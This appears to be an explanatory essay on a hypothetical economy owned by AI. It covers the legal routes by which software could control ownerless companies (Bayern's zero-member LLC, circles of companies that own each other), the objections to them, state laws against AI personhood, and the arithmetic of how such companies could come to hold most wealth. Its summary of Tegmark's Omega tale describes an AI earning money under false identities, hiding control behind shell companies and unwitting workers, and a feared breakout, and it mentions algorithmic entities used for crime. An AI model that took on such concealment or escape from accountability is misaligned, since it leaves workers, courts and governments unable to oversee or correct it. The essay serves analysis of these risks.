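# An economy owned by AI: who would control it, who would work for it, and who could be held to account

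## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

An AI-owned economy is a hypothetical economy in which AI systems control most of the world's assets through companies that no human owns. People still work for these companies, but most of them do not know who or what directs the business. The idea started in fiction and on a blog, and lawyers, economists and legislators have since taken up parts of it.

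Suppose a woman packs boxes in a warehouse. A staffing firm pays her wages. The firm belongs to a holding company (a company that exists to own other companies), which belongs to an investment fund in a second country, which belongs to an entity in a third. That entity has no shareholders, and an AI system holds its bank credentials, signs its contracts and decides what the whole chain does. The packer's supervisor is human, but he gets his targets by email from an office he has never visited. Nobody in the building is lying to her, because nobody there knows more than one layer up the chain. She may want to complain about the targets, but no human in the chain set them.

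### The legal building blocks

A *legal person* is any human being or organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It can also open bank accounts and make donations, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out in a statement reproduced in HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* The most familiar non-human legal person is a company. The staffing firm, not the supervisor, owes the packer her wages, and it still owes them if the supervisor resigns.

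Most companies also have *limited liability*, which means the owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts themselves. Suppose a badly maintained conveyor injures the packer and a court awards her $400,000, but the staffing firm has $50,000 in the bank and rents everything else. She collects $50,000 at best, and the holding company loses only its investment in the staffing firm. Lawmakers accept this because it encourages people to invest, and because someone can normally be held responsible for what the firm does. According to iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* ("Can a company leave its decisions to artificial intelligence?"), a company may have its own assets and limited liability, but the law has never accepted that nobody answers for what it does.

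*Ownership* is a right to the profits and the power, alone or with the other owners, to dismiss the managers. *Control* is the power to decide what is done with an asset, and owners often lack it. Someone with a pension may own a small share of a thousand companies and decide nothing in any of them. Even the people with formal authority pass it to others. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short essay that treats corporations as nonhuman entities already living among us, notes that their human boards "are in the habit of delegating power".

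Two kinds of company are easy to confuse here. In an *AI-run company*, an AI system makes the decisions, but humans still own the company, directly or through other companies, and can take the profits and replace the manager. An *AI-owned company* is under an AI system's control and has no human owner at all, so no human has a right to its profits or to dismiss its manager. The packer's employer is AI-owned.

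In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a bill for "non-human corporations". tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*, a Croatian news report, described companies that would not be required to have human owners, directors or employees, which would leave room for AI-owned ones. In early July CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that the "automated company" in the bill would need a human administrator to oversee it. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* adds that the legal person would be the company and not the AI program, and that in August the governing bloc in the Senate said it would seek changes to require responsible humans. A human administrator would give a court somebody to summon, but since an administrator is not an owner, requiring one does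 not settle who has a right to the profits.

### Four conditions

The warehouse case describes a single chain. For most of an economy to look like it, four things have to be true together:

1. **An AI can hold property**, in its own name or through a company that no human owns. Can an AI own property or a company under present law? Some legal scholars point to the zero-member LLC, a limited liability company that continues to exist after its last owner has left.
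2. **Its holdings grow to a majority.** One ownerless company is a curiosity. How could companies controlled by AI come to hold most assets?
3. **People still work for it, through intermediaries, without knowing who directs them.** An AI able to run the world's companies might not need staff. So why would such an economy employ people, and how do AI systems manage them today? And how do layers of ownership hide who is in control?
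4. **Neither markets, courts nor governments can correct it.** Would competition and customers keep such companies in check? Who can be held liable when an AI-run company does harm? Would a special form of company for AI restore accountability or weaken it? Could governments still tax, regulate or break up an AI-owned economy?

Since all four have to hold, the scenario cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Multiplying four separate estimates would probably give too low a figure, because one can make another more likely. For example, an owner with most of the world's assets can afford many lawyers and lobbyists, which makes it more likely to escape correction.

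### Where the parts come from

None of the idea's best-known sources describes the whole scenario. The oldest part is the chain of companies with no human in it. In Stross's science-fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005), the hero, Manfred Macx, has more than sixteen thousand companies that direct one another. Each has three directors and is itself a director of three others. Each runs a script and receives instructions from its directors, including orders to pass further instructions to the companies it directs. When a lawyer telephones to ask about one of the companies, Macx says that its president, secretary and chair are three more companies, that those three hold all the shares, and that "their regulations are written in Python", a programming language. If every company in such a group belongs only to others in the group, a search for the owner never reaches a person and eventually returns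 to a company already checked.

Macx turns out to be a contractor to the firm, though he says this is "the first time I've ever heard of the company". The unwitting worker therefore already appears in 2005, though as comedy.

Stross also gave the network a weak point. Someone automates lawsuits against it until one arrives every sixteen seconds, some of them for wrongful dismissal by companies that have no employees. Meanwhile the lawyer, who represents Macx's wife in their divorce, has a court order freezing all of Macx's assets, including the shell companies, and offers to unfreeze them once Macx settles. He doesn't need to untangle the network because a court can pressure its human founder, and an AI-owned company would have to have no such person.

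Macx's companies exist because one eccentric set them up. In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested how ordinary firms might gradually become similar. His example starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change is profitable, so none requires bad intentions. Then a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, the result is "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists".

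Alexander then argues against himself, and the objection is a good one. Somebody has to put up the money for the first company. If that company invests in others, and those invest in others again, the chain of ownership should still end in human beings, whom he calls the "stockholders of last resort". (He adds, in brackets, "is this right?") He sees three ways round it:

- Two companies might fall into a closed loop by accident. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other for ever, whether or not any human wants either product.
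- Each layer of companies might want something slightly different from the layer it serves. To put a number on this: if every layer passed on 99% of what the one before it wanted, a hundred layers would pass on about 37%.
- A rich donor might deliberately found an organisation with a purpose of its own, such as paying for mathematics research, and no owner. Alexander thinks such bodies would matter only in proportion to the money they held.

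The objection is a much stronger argument that humans would keep ownership than that they would keep control. Shareholders a hundred layers away might keep a perfect legal title but have no practical say. The donor's route is also open wherever the law permits an entity without owners, so the legal question comes first among the four conditions.

Alexander's economy has almost no workers. The exceptions are the drivers for a ride-hailing program that takes payment in bitcoin and keeps a small cut to pay whoever provides its computing power. He writes that a government could arrest the programmer but could not destroy the business "short of arresting every driver and passenger". That seems too strong to me, and typical of the crypto optimism of 2016. Drivers need licences, insurance and some way to convert bitcoins into rent money, and a government can restrict all of these. Later work, notably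 the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* and the researcher Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, developed the idea of a drift toward such an economy into an argument about competition.

Harari added the legal step from AI-run to AI-owned businesses. In *Homo Deus* he considers the possibility that a tiny elite will own the algorithms that displace workers, then offers an alternative: "the algorithms might themselves become the owners". The quotation comes from *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an excerpt from the book, but the idea is a little older. *No more human rights?* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2016), a review of the book, describes algorithms that "might not only manage businesses, but actually come to own them".

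Harari argues by analogy. Toyota and Argentina have neither bodies nor minds, yet they own land and money and appear in court. Five thousand years ago the Sumerians treated gods such as Enki and Inanna as the owners of much of the country's land. "If gods can possess land and employ people, why not algorithms?" he asks. The analogy shows that the law can treat something that is not human as an owner. It shows less than it seems to about control, because none of the owners in his examples can decide anything, so people decide for them. Officials ran the gods' estates, and directors and ministers act for Toyota and Argentina. An AI system would be the first such owner able to make decisions without people, and the precedents don't show how the law would cope with that. Harari also doesn't explain in the excerpt why algorithms would employ people, and his main forecast there is a "useless class"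 of people whom nobody can profitably employ.

"The Tale of the Omega Team" (reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*), the prelude to *Life 3.0* by the physicist Tegmark (2017), gives the fullest treatment of the unwitting workforce. A secret group inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus, which begins by doing small online tasks under thousands of false identities and earns more than two dollars for each dollar of computing it rents. The group caps these earnings at about $1 million a day to avoid attention, then moves into animated films. Within three months, the media business takes in over $100 million a day.

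The group then hires many people. Screenwriters work as decoys, and none of them has heard of Prometheus. Scientists receive research reports written by Prometheus and believe they came from colleagues at other sites. Engineers build and run data centres for seemingly unaffiliated shell companies. They think they work in ordinary commercial cloud computing and have "no idea what was computed there". The world sees a boom of unrelated start-ups, and a team of lawyers hides the fact that one group controls them all "through a series of intermediaries".

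This is very close to the packer's position, with the large difference that humans are in charge. The group keeps Prometheus cut off from the internet and uses it as an adviser. It also refuses to build robotic construction facilities that Prometheus could control directly, for fear that the AI would break out, and this is why it needs to hire some of its human scientists and engineers. An AI acting for itself would not have this reason to hire people, although it might still want them as cover, or for work that robots did badly. The tale makes concealment at scale easy to picture, but it is weak evidence that concealment would succeed, since Tegmark could decide how observant the journalists, tax offices and disgruntled ex-employees would be.

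### Takeover by force, and human owners of AI

Many warnings about AI concern something more sudden. Harari mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that an AI more intelligent than humans might exterminate them. Alexander thought a sudden break was more likely than his own ascended economy, because he expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it.

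An AI-owned economy depends on property law, unlike an AI takeover by force. The AI's title to a warehouse is worth something only because courts evict trespassers and banks honour payments. Governments can change which titles they recognise, which gives them a power over an AI owner that they would not have against an armed takeover. Ownership and force can also be combined, as they are near the end of the Omega tale, when coups and mass uprisings topple the few rulers who refuse to be bought.

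The other similar scenario is an economy in which a few humans own the AI systems and, through them, nearly everything else. The packer in the warehouse could not tell it from an economy owned by AI. The difference is whether a human at the top of the chain has a right to the profits and can dismiss the manager. If so, the problem is extreme inequality, and the old remedies can still be applied to someone. Governments can tax that person, courts can imprison him, and his control will end when he dies. tportal reports that Harari, in his reply to Milei, warned that the threat of prison does not frighten an AI.

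An owner who signs whatever the system recommends falls between the two cases. On paper, his company is run by AI but not owned by it. In *Week Three*, Chace quotes a line from *Homo Deus* in which all-knowing algorithms begin as "oracles", become "agents" and end as "sovereigns". The owner's system could go through most of that sequence without him transferring any shares. He would keep the right to dismiss the system, but he could use that right only if somebody still knew how to run the business.

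## Can an AI own property or a company under present law?

An AI cannot own anything in its own name. Present law treats software as property, and one piece of property cannot hold title to another. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that a robot cannot be sued at present because it has no legal status, so anyone it injures has to sue somebody else. Lawyers distinguish between subjects, who hold rights, and objects, over which subjects hold them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) considers how that distinction should apply to AI systems as they become more autonomous. Because AI systems are currently objects and companies are subjects, the most promising way for an AI to own property is through a company.

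An object can still control money. Whoever knows the private key to a bitcoin account can spend what is in it without proving their identity to a bank. The Florida State law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a program could use such an account to run a network of vending machines. It would pay people in bitcoin to install and restock the machines, after checking that they had done the work.

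But that program would have no right that a court would enforce. If a thief copied its key and emptied the account, the program could not sue. A human being might also claim the coins. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that when nobody can trace a thing to its original owner, property law can assign it a new one to keep it from staying ownerless. Fagan adds that AI systems able to copy themselves and trade independently complicate these rules, which depend on tracing things to somebody.

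The closest American ruling comes from copyright law. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let a computer scientist register a picture with his AI system as its author. The court reasoned in part that copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine cannot own property.

### Bayern's four steps

Bayern's proposal leaves the software as an object and gives it a company to direct. He wants it to have only the basic powers of a legal person, and leaves constitutional rights aside. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique as follows:

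1. A founder registers a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an LLC's owner.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. Under this agreement the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the company the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
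4. She withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company now owns the software that directs it. A company of this kind could be at the top of the warehouse packer's chain.

Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, a chapter of his book *Autonomous Organizations*, stresses that the technique works regardless of the software's "intelligence". A simple program that holds money in escrow until both sides of a sale have met their obligations would be enough. The software needs some way of getting a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder can put one on retainer before she leaves.

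Lawyers have little quarrel with the first three steps. Single-member LLCs are common, and LLCs can own computers and code. Someone might object that an agreement to obey software is too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the drafter can always make this one more precise. Lawyers disagree mainly about the founder's withdrawal.

### The ninety-day clause

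More than twenty American states base their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). The events that dissolve a company under RULLCA include "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

On its face, the ninety-day clause defeats the scheme, because the founder's company would dissolve after three months. But Bayern argues that the clause is only a *default rule*, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. RULLCA separately lists the rules that no agreement can override. That list includes a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud or illegality, but not the ninety-day clause. The official comment to the 2013 version also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or by the state. So the founder could write into the agreement, before she withdraws, that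 the company will continue indefinitely without members.

The drafters had a more ordinary situation in mind. Bayern gives the example of an LLC that manages a family's assets. Both parents die, and the operating agreement gives the children thirty days to decide whether to become members. The company has no members for up to thirty days, and it would be silly to dissolve it for that reason.

Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, quotes a clause in New York law that lets a company without members continue for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". He finds this even more suggestive than RULLCA, but it is probably weaker support. The full clause gives the last member's legal representative that period to agree to continue the company and to bring in a new member. Even if the operating agreement set the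 period at a thousand years, it would still be a deadline for finding a member, and a court could easily hold that the clause doesn't cover a company designed never to have one.

### Scherer's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most sustained case against Bayern, first in blog posts and then in a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). His central claim is that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and because it puts members or managers in charge, he infers that an LLC must always have some. He also argues that nothing in RULLCA authorises an operating agreement to set when a company must dissolve.

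Bayern has good answers to most of this. New York's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute describes a company with no members. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. RULLCA also allows a company to start without members, because law firms like to keep "shelf" companies ready for clients. If a definition made a memberless LLC impossible, none of these provisions would make sense. Scherer also relied on the New York statute's reference to a manager as "him or her", but this is very weak evidence that a manager must be human, since companies there have managed other companies for decades.

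Scherer's better argument is that legislators who allowed for a dead parent or a shelf company did not intend to approve a business that will never have an owner, and judges do sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when the result seems absurd to them. Bayern responds by asking how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out that a robot is behind the company and sue. It is unclear what they have lost, or whether the seller would get her house back and keep the $350,000 as well if the court dissolved the company.

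Bayern picked neighbours as the plaintiffs, and they would make poor ones. The people most likely to sue would have money at stake: the founder's creditors, her heirs or a divorcing husband. They would argue that her withdrawal never took effect and she still owns the company, or that she gave it her assets to put them beyond the plaintiffs' reach. A judge who agreed could simply return the company to the founder or her estate, without undoing any sales. The divorce lawyer in *Accelerando* takes roughly this approach.

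No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC controlled by software, twelve years after Bayern first described one. His reading of RULLCA is the better reading of the words, but a court might still reject it. He also argues that dissolution would not be the end, because a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that person could follow an algorithm. This would only give an AI more time, since winding up means paying the company's debts and closing the business.

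### Companies that own each other, and members who can't agree

The founder can avoid the argument about memberless companies by setting up two companies that own each other, a smaller version of Stross's network. She creates LLC A and LLC B, gives each an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software's decisions, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, as Scherer's definition requires, and no human being owns either.

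Corporate law prohibits some of this for ordinary corporations. In Delaware, a corporation cannot vote its own shares, and neither can another corporation that it controls. The rule stops managers from using those shares to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally have no equivalent. Even if they did, A and B would never have to vote, because their agreements already settle who decides.

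Bayern also imagines an LLC that keeps human members but takes away their power. Its 1,000 members are strangers around the world, each paid a small fee to join. Any new decision or change to the agreement requires 990 of them to agree. The founder pays twenty members a little more to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then agree, so the software stays in charge.

Four friends who promise one another not to interfere would achieve much the same thing, but with less certainty. A single friendly owner would not be enough, because she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

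This last device makes it hard to tell an AI-run company from an AI-owned one. The 1,000 members are owners on paper, but they can't dismiss the manager. If the agreement also gives them no share of the profits, they have nothing a normal owner would recognise as ownership. The company should probably count as AI-owned.

Even Scherer saw no provisions that would obviously prevent practical arrangements like these. They are therefore a safer basis for the scenario than the zero-member LLC, though a court could still decide that a circle of companies has no real owner and look for a human to treat as the owner.

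### From a legal curiosity to a threat

Bayern presents autonomous companies as potentially useful. For example, a vending network that owes nobody a profit might charge less for a sandwich. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki of UCLA accepts the legal argument but draws a much darker conclusion from it. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity with no human controllers, even if it has human owners on paper.

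He argues that such an entity lets an algorithm benefit from the company's rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers, speak freely, spend on political campaigns and be protected against unreasonable searches. The algorithm can also pass these benefits to other algorithms by forming more companies for them to run.

LoPucki expects these entities to do best at crime, because they can't be imprisoned. He repeats another commentator's suggestion of an assassination brokerage, which would match killers with customers and launder its fees through shell companies. His argument that a company gives an algorithm an identity matters more for an AI-owned economy. With that identity, the algorithm can build up wealth and trade with people who don't know what they are dealing with.

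He blames four features of the law. Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of entity in most countries. Entities can move easily from one legal system to another. Governments often can't tell who controls the entities they register. Governments also compete for registrations, so none has much reason to be strict.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, explains that American law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons (human beings), while the managers of other firms may be legal persons such as companies. An AI could write every decision that a corporate board adopts, but human directors would still have to adopt them.

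LoPucki also assumed too quickly that the entities could support themselves. He reasoned that algorithms had beaten the best human players at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, and that most commentators thought similarly sophisticated software could run a profitable business. Winning at Go is poor evidence that a program can deal with a supplier who delivers late and lies about it. But his legal argument doesn't depend on how good the software was in 2018.

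In 2023 the law professor Daniel Gervais and the AI researcher John Nay discussed the zero-member LLC in the journal *Science*. In a popular version published by Technical.ly, they note that several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC, and that in some an LLC can have no human owner, for example after all the partners have died. They concede that legislators were probably not thinking of AI, and they propose teaching AI systems to obey the law. Their argument relies on the same statutes as Bayern's, so it makes his claim more prominent but adds no independent legal support.

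### Foundations, trusts and Wyoming's DAO company

Companies without human owners existed long before AI. A *foundation* is a legal person with assets and a stated purpose but no owners. Foundations control some of Denmark's largest businesses, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. A *purpose trust* holds assets for a goal instead of for particular people. In 2022 the family that owned the American clothing firm Patagonia put all the company's voting shares into a purpose trust.

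In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so has no owner.

So it is easier to set up an entity with no owner than one with no people in charge. A foundation has a board, and in many countries a public authority supervises it. A trust needs a trustee to hold legal title to the assets, and the trustee must be a legal person, which an AI is not. But the trustee could be a company, and if that company is one of Bayern's LLCs, an AI is in effect the trustee. Regulators and courts could object, and they have more grounds to do so under trust law than under LLC law, because trustees owe duties that judges are used to enforcing.

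Some states have gone further and changed their business law to accommodate businesses that run on code (Reyes, 2021). Vermont, for instance, created a type of LLC that can use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance.

Wyoming's 2021 statute went furthest. It allows a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO (a group that manages shared assets through votes and code on a blockchain), to register as an LLC. Its original version also let such a company be "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

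Legislators soon reconsidered the statute. MIT's page for an episode of its *Idea Flow* series on the statute reports that they debated how to ensure "meaningful human control" over these companies. It also raises the question of how the authority that can dissolve such a company would find out that no human was left in control. The legislature amended the statute in 2022. Management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts, so a company managed by smart contracts alone no longer fits the text. The statute also requires that the smart contracts can be updated.

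Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student law clinic that explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold a membership interest in one. The default rule would prevent an AI from holding the interest in its own name, because members have to be persons, but a company under the AI's control could hold it instead.

Two newer proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Company (in a 2026 Delaware draft bill) and the Algorithmic Corporation, would create rules for AI managers instead of relying on gaps in existing law.

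### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho was the first state to pass a law against AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood (2026)*, an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, traces the law to Representative Tammy Nichols, who warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot sex workers. Her own bill was number 647, but the version that became law was a committee bill, number 720. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). Its main provision, in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), is that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law also preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho recognised before it took effect.

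This has almost no effect on Bayern's technique, which doesn't require the state to grant an AI personhood. The LLC is the legal person, and the AI only decides what the LLC does. Utah's 2024 law, which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, among other things, also fails to cover this arrangement.

More recent bills also address ownership and management. Lawyers on *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describe state proposals on whether AI can own property, sue or marry. They explain that the sponsors want responsibility to stay with the people behind a system.

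Missouri's House Bill 1769 would bar AI systems from owning property, having legal personhood or serving in corporate leadership roles, according to the machine-written summary on BillTrack50's page *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026). The last action listed on that page is a committee vote of 10 to 0 in favour on 26 February 2026, which leaves the bill far from enactment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would likewise deny AI systems personhood and property ownership and bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers.

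A ban on AI managers would address the problem more directly, but as Bayern pointed out years earlier, it is hard to say when software becomes a manager. Companies already let software set pay rises and accept orders, and an operating agreement could require everyone to follow the software's decisions. If the agreement also named a human manager whose job was to carry out those decisions, a court would have to look beyond his title to decide whether the software was the manager.

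A state could stop ownerless LLCs without mentioning AI, by making the ninety-day limit mandatory and requiring every chain of ownership to end in at least one human with real rights. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on. But one state acting alone would achieve little, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

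### Manfred in Ohio

In May 2026 a claim circulated that an AI agent called Manfred, like Stross's hero, had formed a company in Ohio. Even if the claim is true, forming a company is a much smaller step than owning one. In Ohio, one or more persons form an LLC by signing a short document and filing it with the state. Software can fill in and submit the form, but it isn't a person, so a human or an existing company must be the legal signer.

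The signer doesn't have to be an owner either. An LLC's members own it, and they are normally identified in the operating agreement, which Ohio does not require companies to file. If Manfred's company has a human member with the usual rights, it is at most AI-run, and its owner can dismiss Manfred. For the company to be AI-owned, its human founder would have had to withdraw as Bayern describes or set up a circle of companies. A claim about who filed the form is not evidence that either happened.

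## How could companies controlled by AI come to hold most assets?

If a court accepted one of Bayern's ownerless companies, the world would have one business without a human owner, perhaps a chain of vending machines, and people would still own almost everything else. Such companies could come to hold most of the world's assets only if their wealth grew faster than everyone else's for a long time, or if people handed wealth over to them.

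### The arithmetic

Let *s* be the share of the world's wealth that AI-controlled companies hold. Their wealth grows at a rate *a*, and everyone else's grows at a rate *h*. The ratio between the two is *s*/(1 − *s*), which equals 1 when each side has half. If AI-held wealth grows at 12% a year and the rest at 2%, the ratio grows at 10% a year (with continuous compounding), and in general it grows at *a* − *h*. So the number of years until AI-controlled companies hold half is

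*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*a* − *h*)

where *s* is the share they start with and ln is the natural logarithm.

If AI-owned companies start with 0.01% of the world's wealth, and that wealth is about $500 trillion, they hold $50 billion, roughly the value of one large listed company. To reach half, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's has to grow 9,999-fold, and the natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21. With a gap of 10 percentage points a year between *a* and *h*, this takes 9.21/0.10, or about 92 years. With a gap of 30 points, it takes about 31. These gaps are assumptions, because there are no AI-owned companies of any significant size to measure.

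| Gap (*a* − *h*) | Years from 0.01% to half | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 921 | 460 |
| 3 points | 307 | 153 |
| 10 points | 92 | 46 |
| 30 points | 31 | 15 |

Starting size matters less than one might expect. A vending business worth $500,000 has a billionth of the world's wealth. With a 10-point gap, it would need 207 years to reach half, a little over twice the 92 years needed by a company 100,000 times its size. The growth would also be easy to overlook, because even in the 92-year case, AI-controlled companies would take 46 years to reach 1%.

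A large gap between the growth rates of AI-held wealth and everyone else's becomes much harder to sustain as the AI-held share grows, because total wealth grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share. Suppose total wealth grows at 5% a year and the gap is 30 points. At the start, AI-held wealth grows at about 35% and everyone else's at about 5%. Plenty of start-ups have grown at 35% for a few years. Once AI-controlled companies hold half of all wealth, their wealth grows at 20% and everyone else's shrinks by 10% a year, which people would presumably act to stop. With that gap, everyone else could keep getting richer only if total wealth grew by more than 15% a year, which would itself be an economic explosion.

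### What the owners take out

The growth rate *a* is the return on a company's assets, minus tax and payments to its owners. Suppose an AI-run company earns 15% a year on its assets, pays a fifth of that in tax, and pays its owners nothing, which leaves 12%. If everyone else's wealth grows at 5%, the gap is 7 percentage points, and a starting share of 0.01% of all assets would grow to half in about 132 years.

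But this company has a human owner. If she withdraws 7% of its assets every year, it grows at 5% like everything else and its share of all assets stays the same. If she withdraws the full 12%, it stops growing and its share falls. However good AI is at business, the companies it controls can come to hold most assets only if their owners are absent, or are unable or unwilling to take the profits.

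Like a foundation, an AI-owned company has no human owners. American law typically requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but in the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect this rule to become close to meaningless, because they think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%. A foundation that earned 30% a year and spent 5% would still grow by 25%.

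A company may also have owners who can't get at its money. The thousand members of Bayern's hypothetical LLC are an extreme example, but ordinary shareholders can't usually order a dividend either, because the board decides. Courts rarely force a company to pay one, though in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made Ford pay its shareholders about $19 million that Henry Ford preferred to spend on expansion.

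Owners who leave profits in a company most often do so because they don't want to take them out. Someone whose company earns 12% when her other investments earn 5% has a good reason to leave her money where it is. If she needs cash, she can sell some shares without taking anything out of the company. Berkshire Hathaway has paid no dividend since 1967, and few of its shareholders complain. AI-run companies could therefore grow very large with attentive human owners who are delighted with the results and still have the right to change their minds about leaving the money in.

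Having no owners would also make it harder for a company to raise money. A company can't sell shares without acquiring shareholders, so an AI-owned company would have to fund its growth from profits and loans. The leading AI developers have raised enormous sums from outside investors. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a single funding round in which OpenAI raised $110 billion.

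### Why AI-controlled companies might grow faster

The most obvious advantage of a company controlled by AI is speed. A program can reprice a delivery contract at any hour, while a human board meets a few times a year. Speed helps a lot in trading and advertising, but less in building a power station, where work has to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

AI managers would also be cheap to copy. A good human warehouse manager takes years to train and can run one site. Once an AI system can run a warehouse well, a company can run another copy for the price of the computing. But competitors can probably buy the same system and get the same advantage, so copying creates a lasting gap only if some companies have a system that others can't get.

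The third advantage is thrift. People spend part of their wealth on groceries, school fees and funerals, whereas an AI-owned company has no household to support. Trammell and Patel point out that when almost all income comes from investments, those who persistently save more end up among those with the highest incomes, whatever their reason for saving. Suppose everyone earns 7% a year, people spend four percentage points of that and AI-owned companies reinvest everything. The companies' wealth would grow four points a year faster, and their share of all assets would rise from 0.01% to half in about 230 years, even if the AI systems were no better at investing than anyone else.

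A company with no household to support might still spend money on things that earn nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a later stage of automation in which autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Spending on more factories raises *a*. Spending on mathematics research, as the donor's organisation does in Scott Alexander's post, is a form of consumption and slows the growth.

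People might also have to sell assets to cover their living expenses, especially if AI pushes wages down. A woman who sells her house to an AI-owned company for $400,000 has $400,000 instead of a house, so the sale itself doesn't make her poorer. She gets poorer as she spends the money, and AI-controlled companies gain only to the extent that her spending becomes their profit. Trammell and Patel think a family that spent all its capital in a fully automated economy could essentially never recover.

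Most families, though, own too little for forced sales to change who holds most of the world's assets. According to the same essay, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the public shares that households hold, and the richest 1% own 54%. Forced sales could ruin most people and still leave most assets with the rich, who wouldn't need to sell anything.

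### Falling returns, competition and land

Returns tend to fall as capital accumulates because each extra machine adds less value than the one before. As Albrecht (2026) explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a larger stock of equipment also loses more to depreciation. Savers stop adding to the stock once the return after depreciation falls to the minimum they require to delay spending, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3–5% a year.

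This would limit the amount of capital, but it might not stop AI-owned companies from acquiring most of it. Albrecht's savers all want roughly the same reward for waiting. If an AI-owned company needed no such reward, it would keep investing when the return fell to 2%. Human savers would find that return too low and begin to spend their capital, while the company kept buying. Economists have known a version of this result since 1928, when Frank Ramsey suggested that the more patient part of a society would end up with all the capital. Low returns would slow this process but not reverse it.

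Depreciation is a more serious problem for companies whose wealth consists of computers. Trammell and Patel quote an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used to run AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. Albrecht adds that the progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. A company with all its wealth in chips would have to earn 30% a year just to keep that wealth from shrinking, a problem that landowners don't have.

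Competition would also push returns down, at least if no single AI developer can shut out the others. Economists have disagreed about whether one could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable AI models would tend towards *natural monopoly*, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. Training a model is very expensive and answering one more question costs very little, so the biggest firm can spread that expense over the most customers.

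Goldstein and Salib reply that rivals can copy a leader's achievement cheaply if they accept being about six months behind. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but say that OpenAI's does too. They also argue that user data no longer matters much, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. The company with the most users therefore doesn't automatically get the best model.

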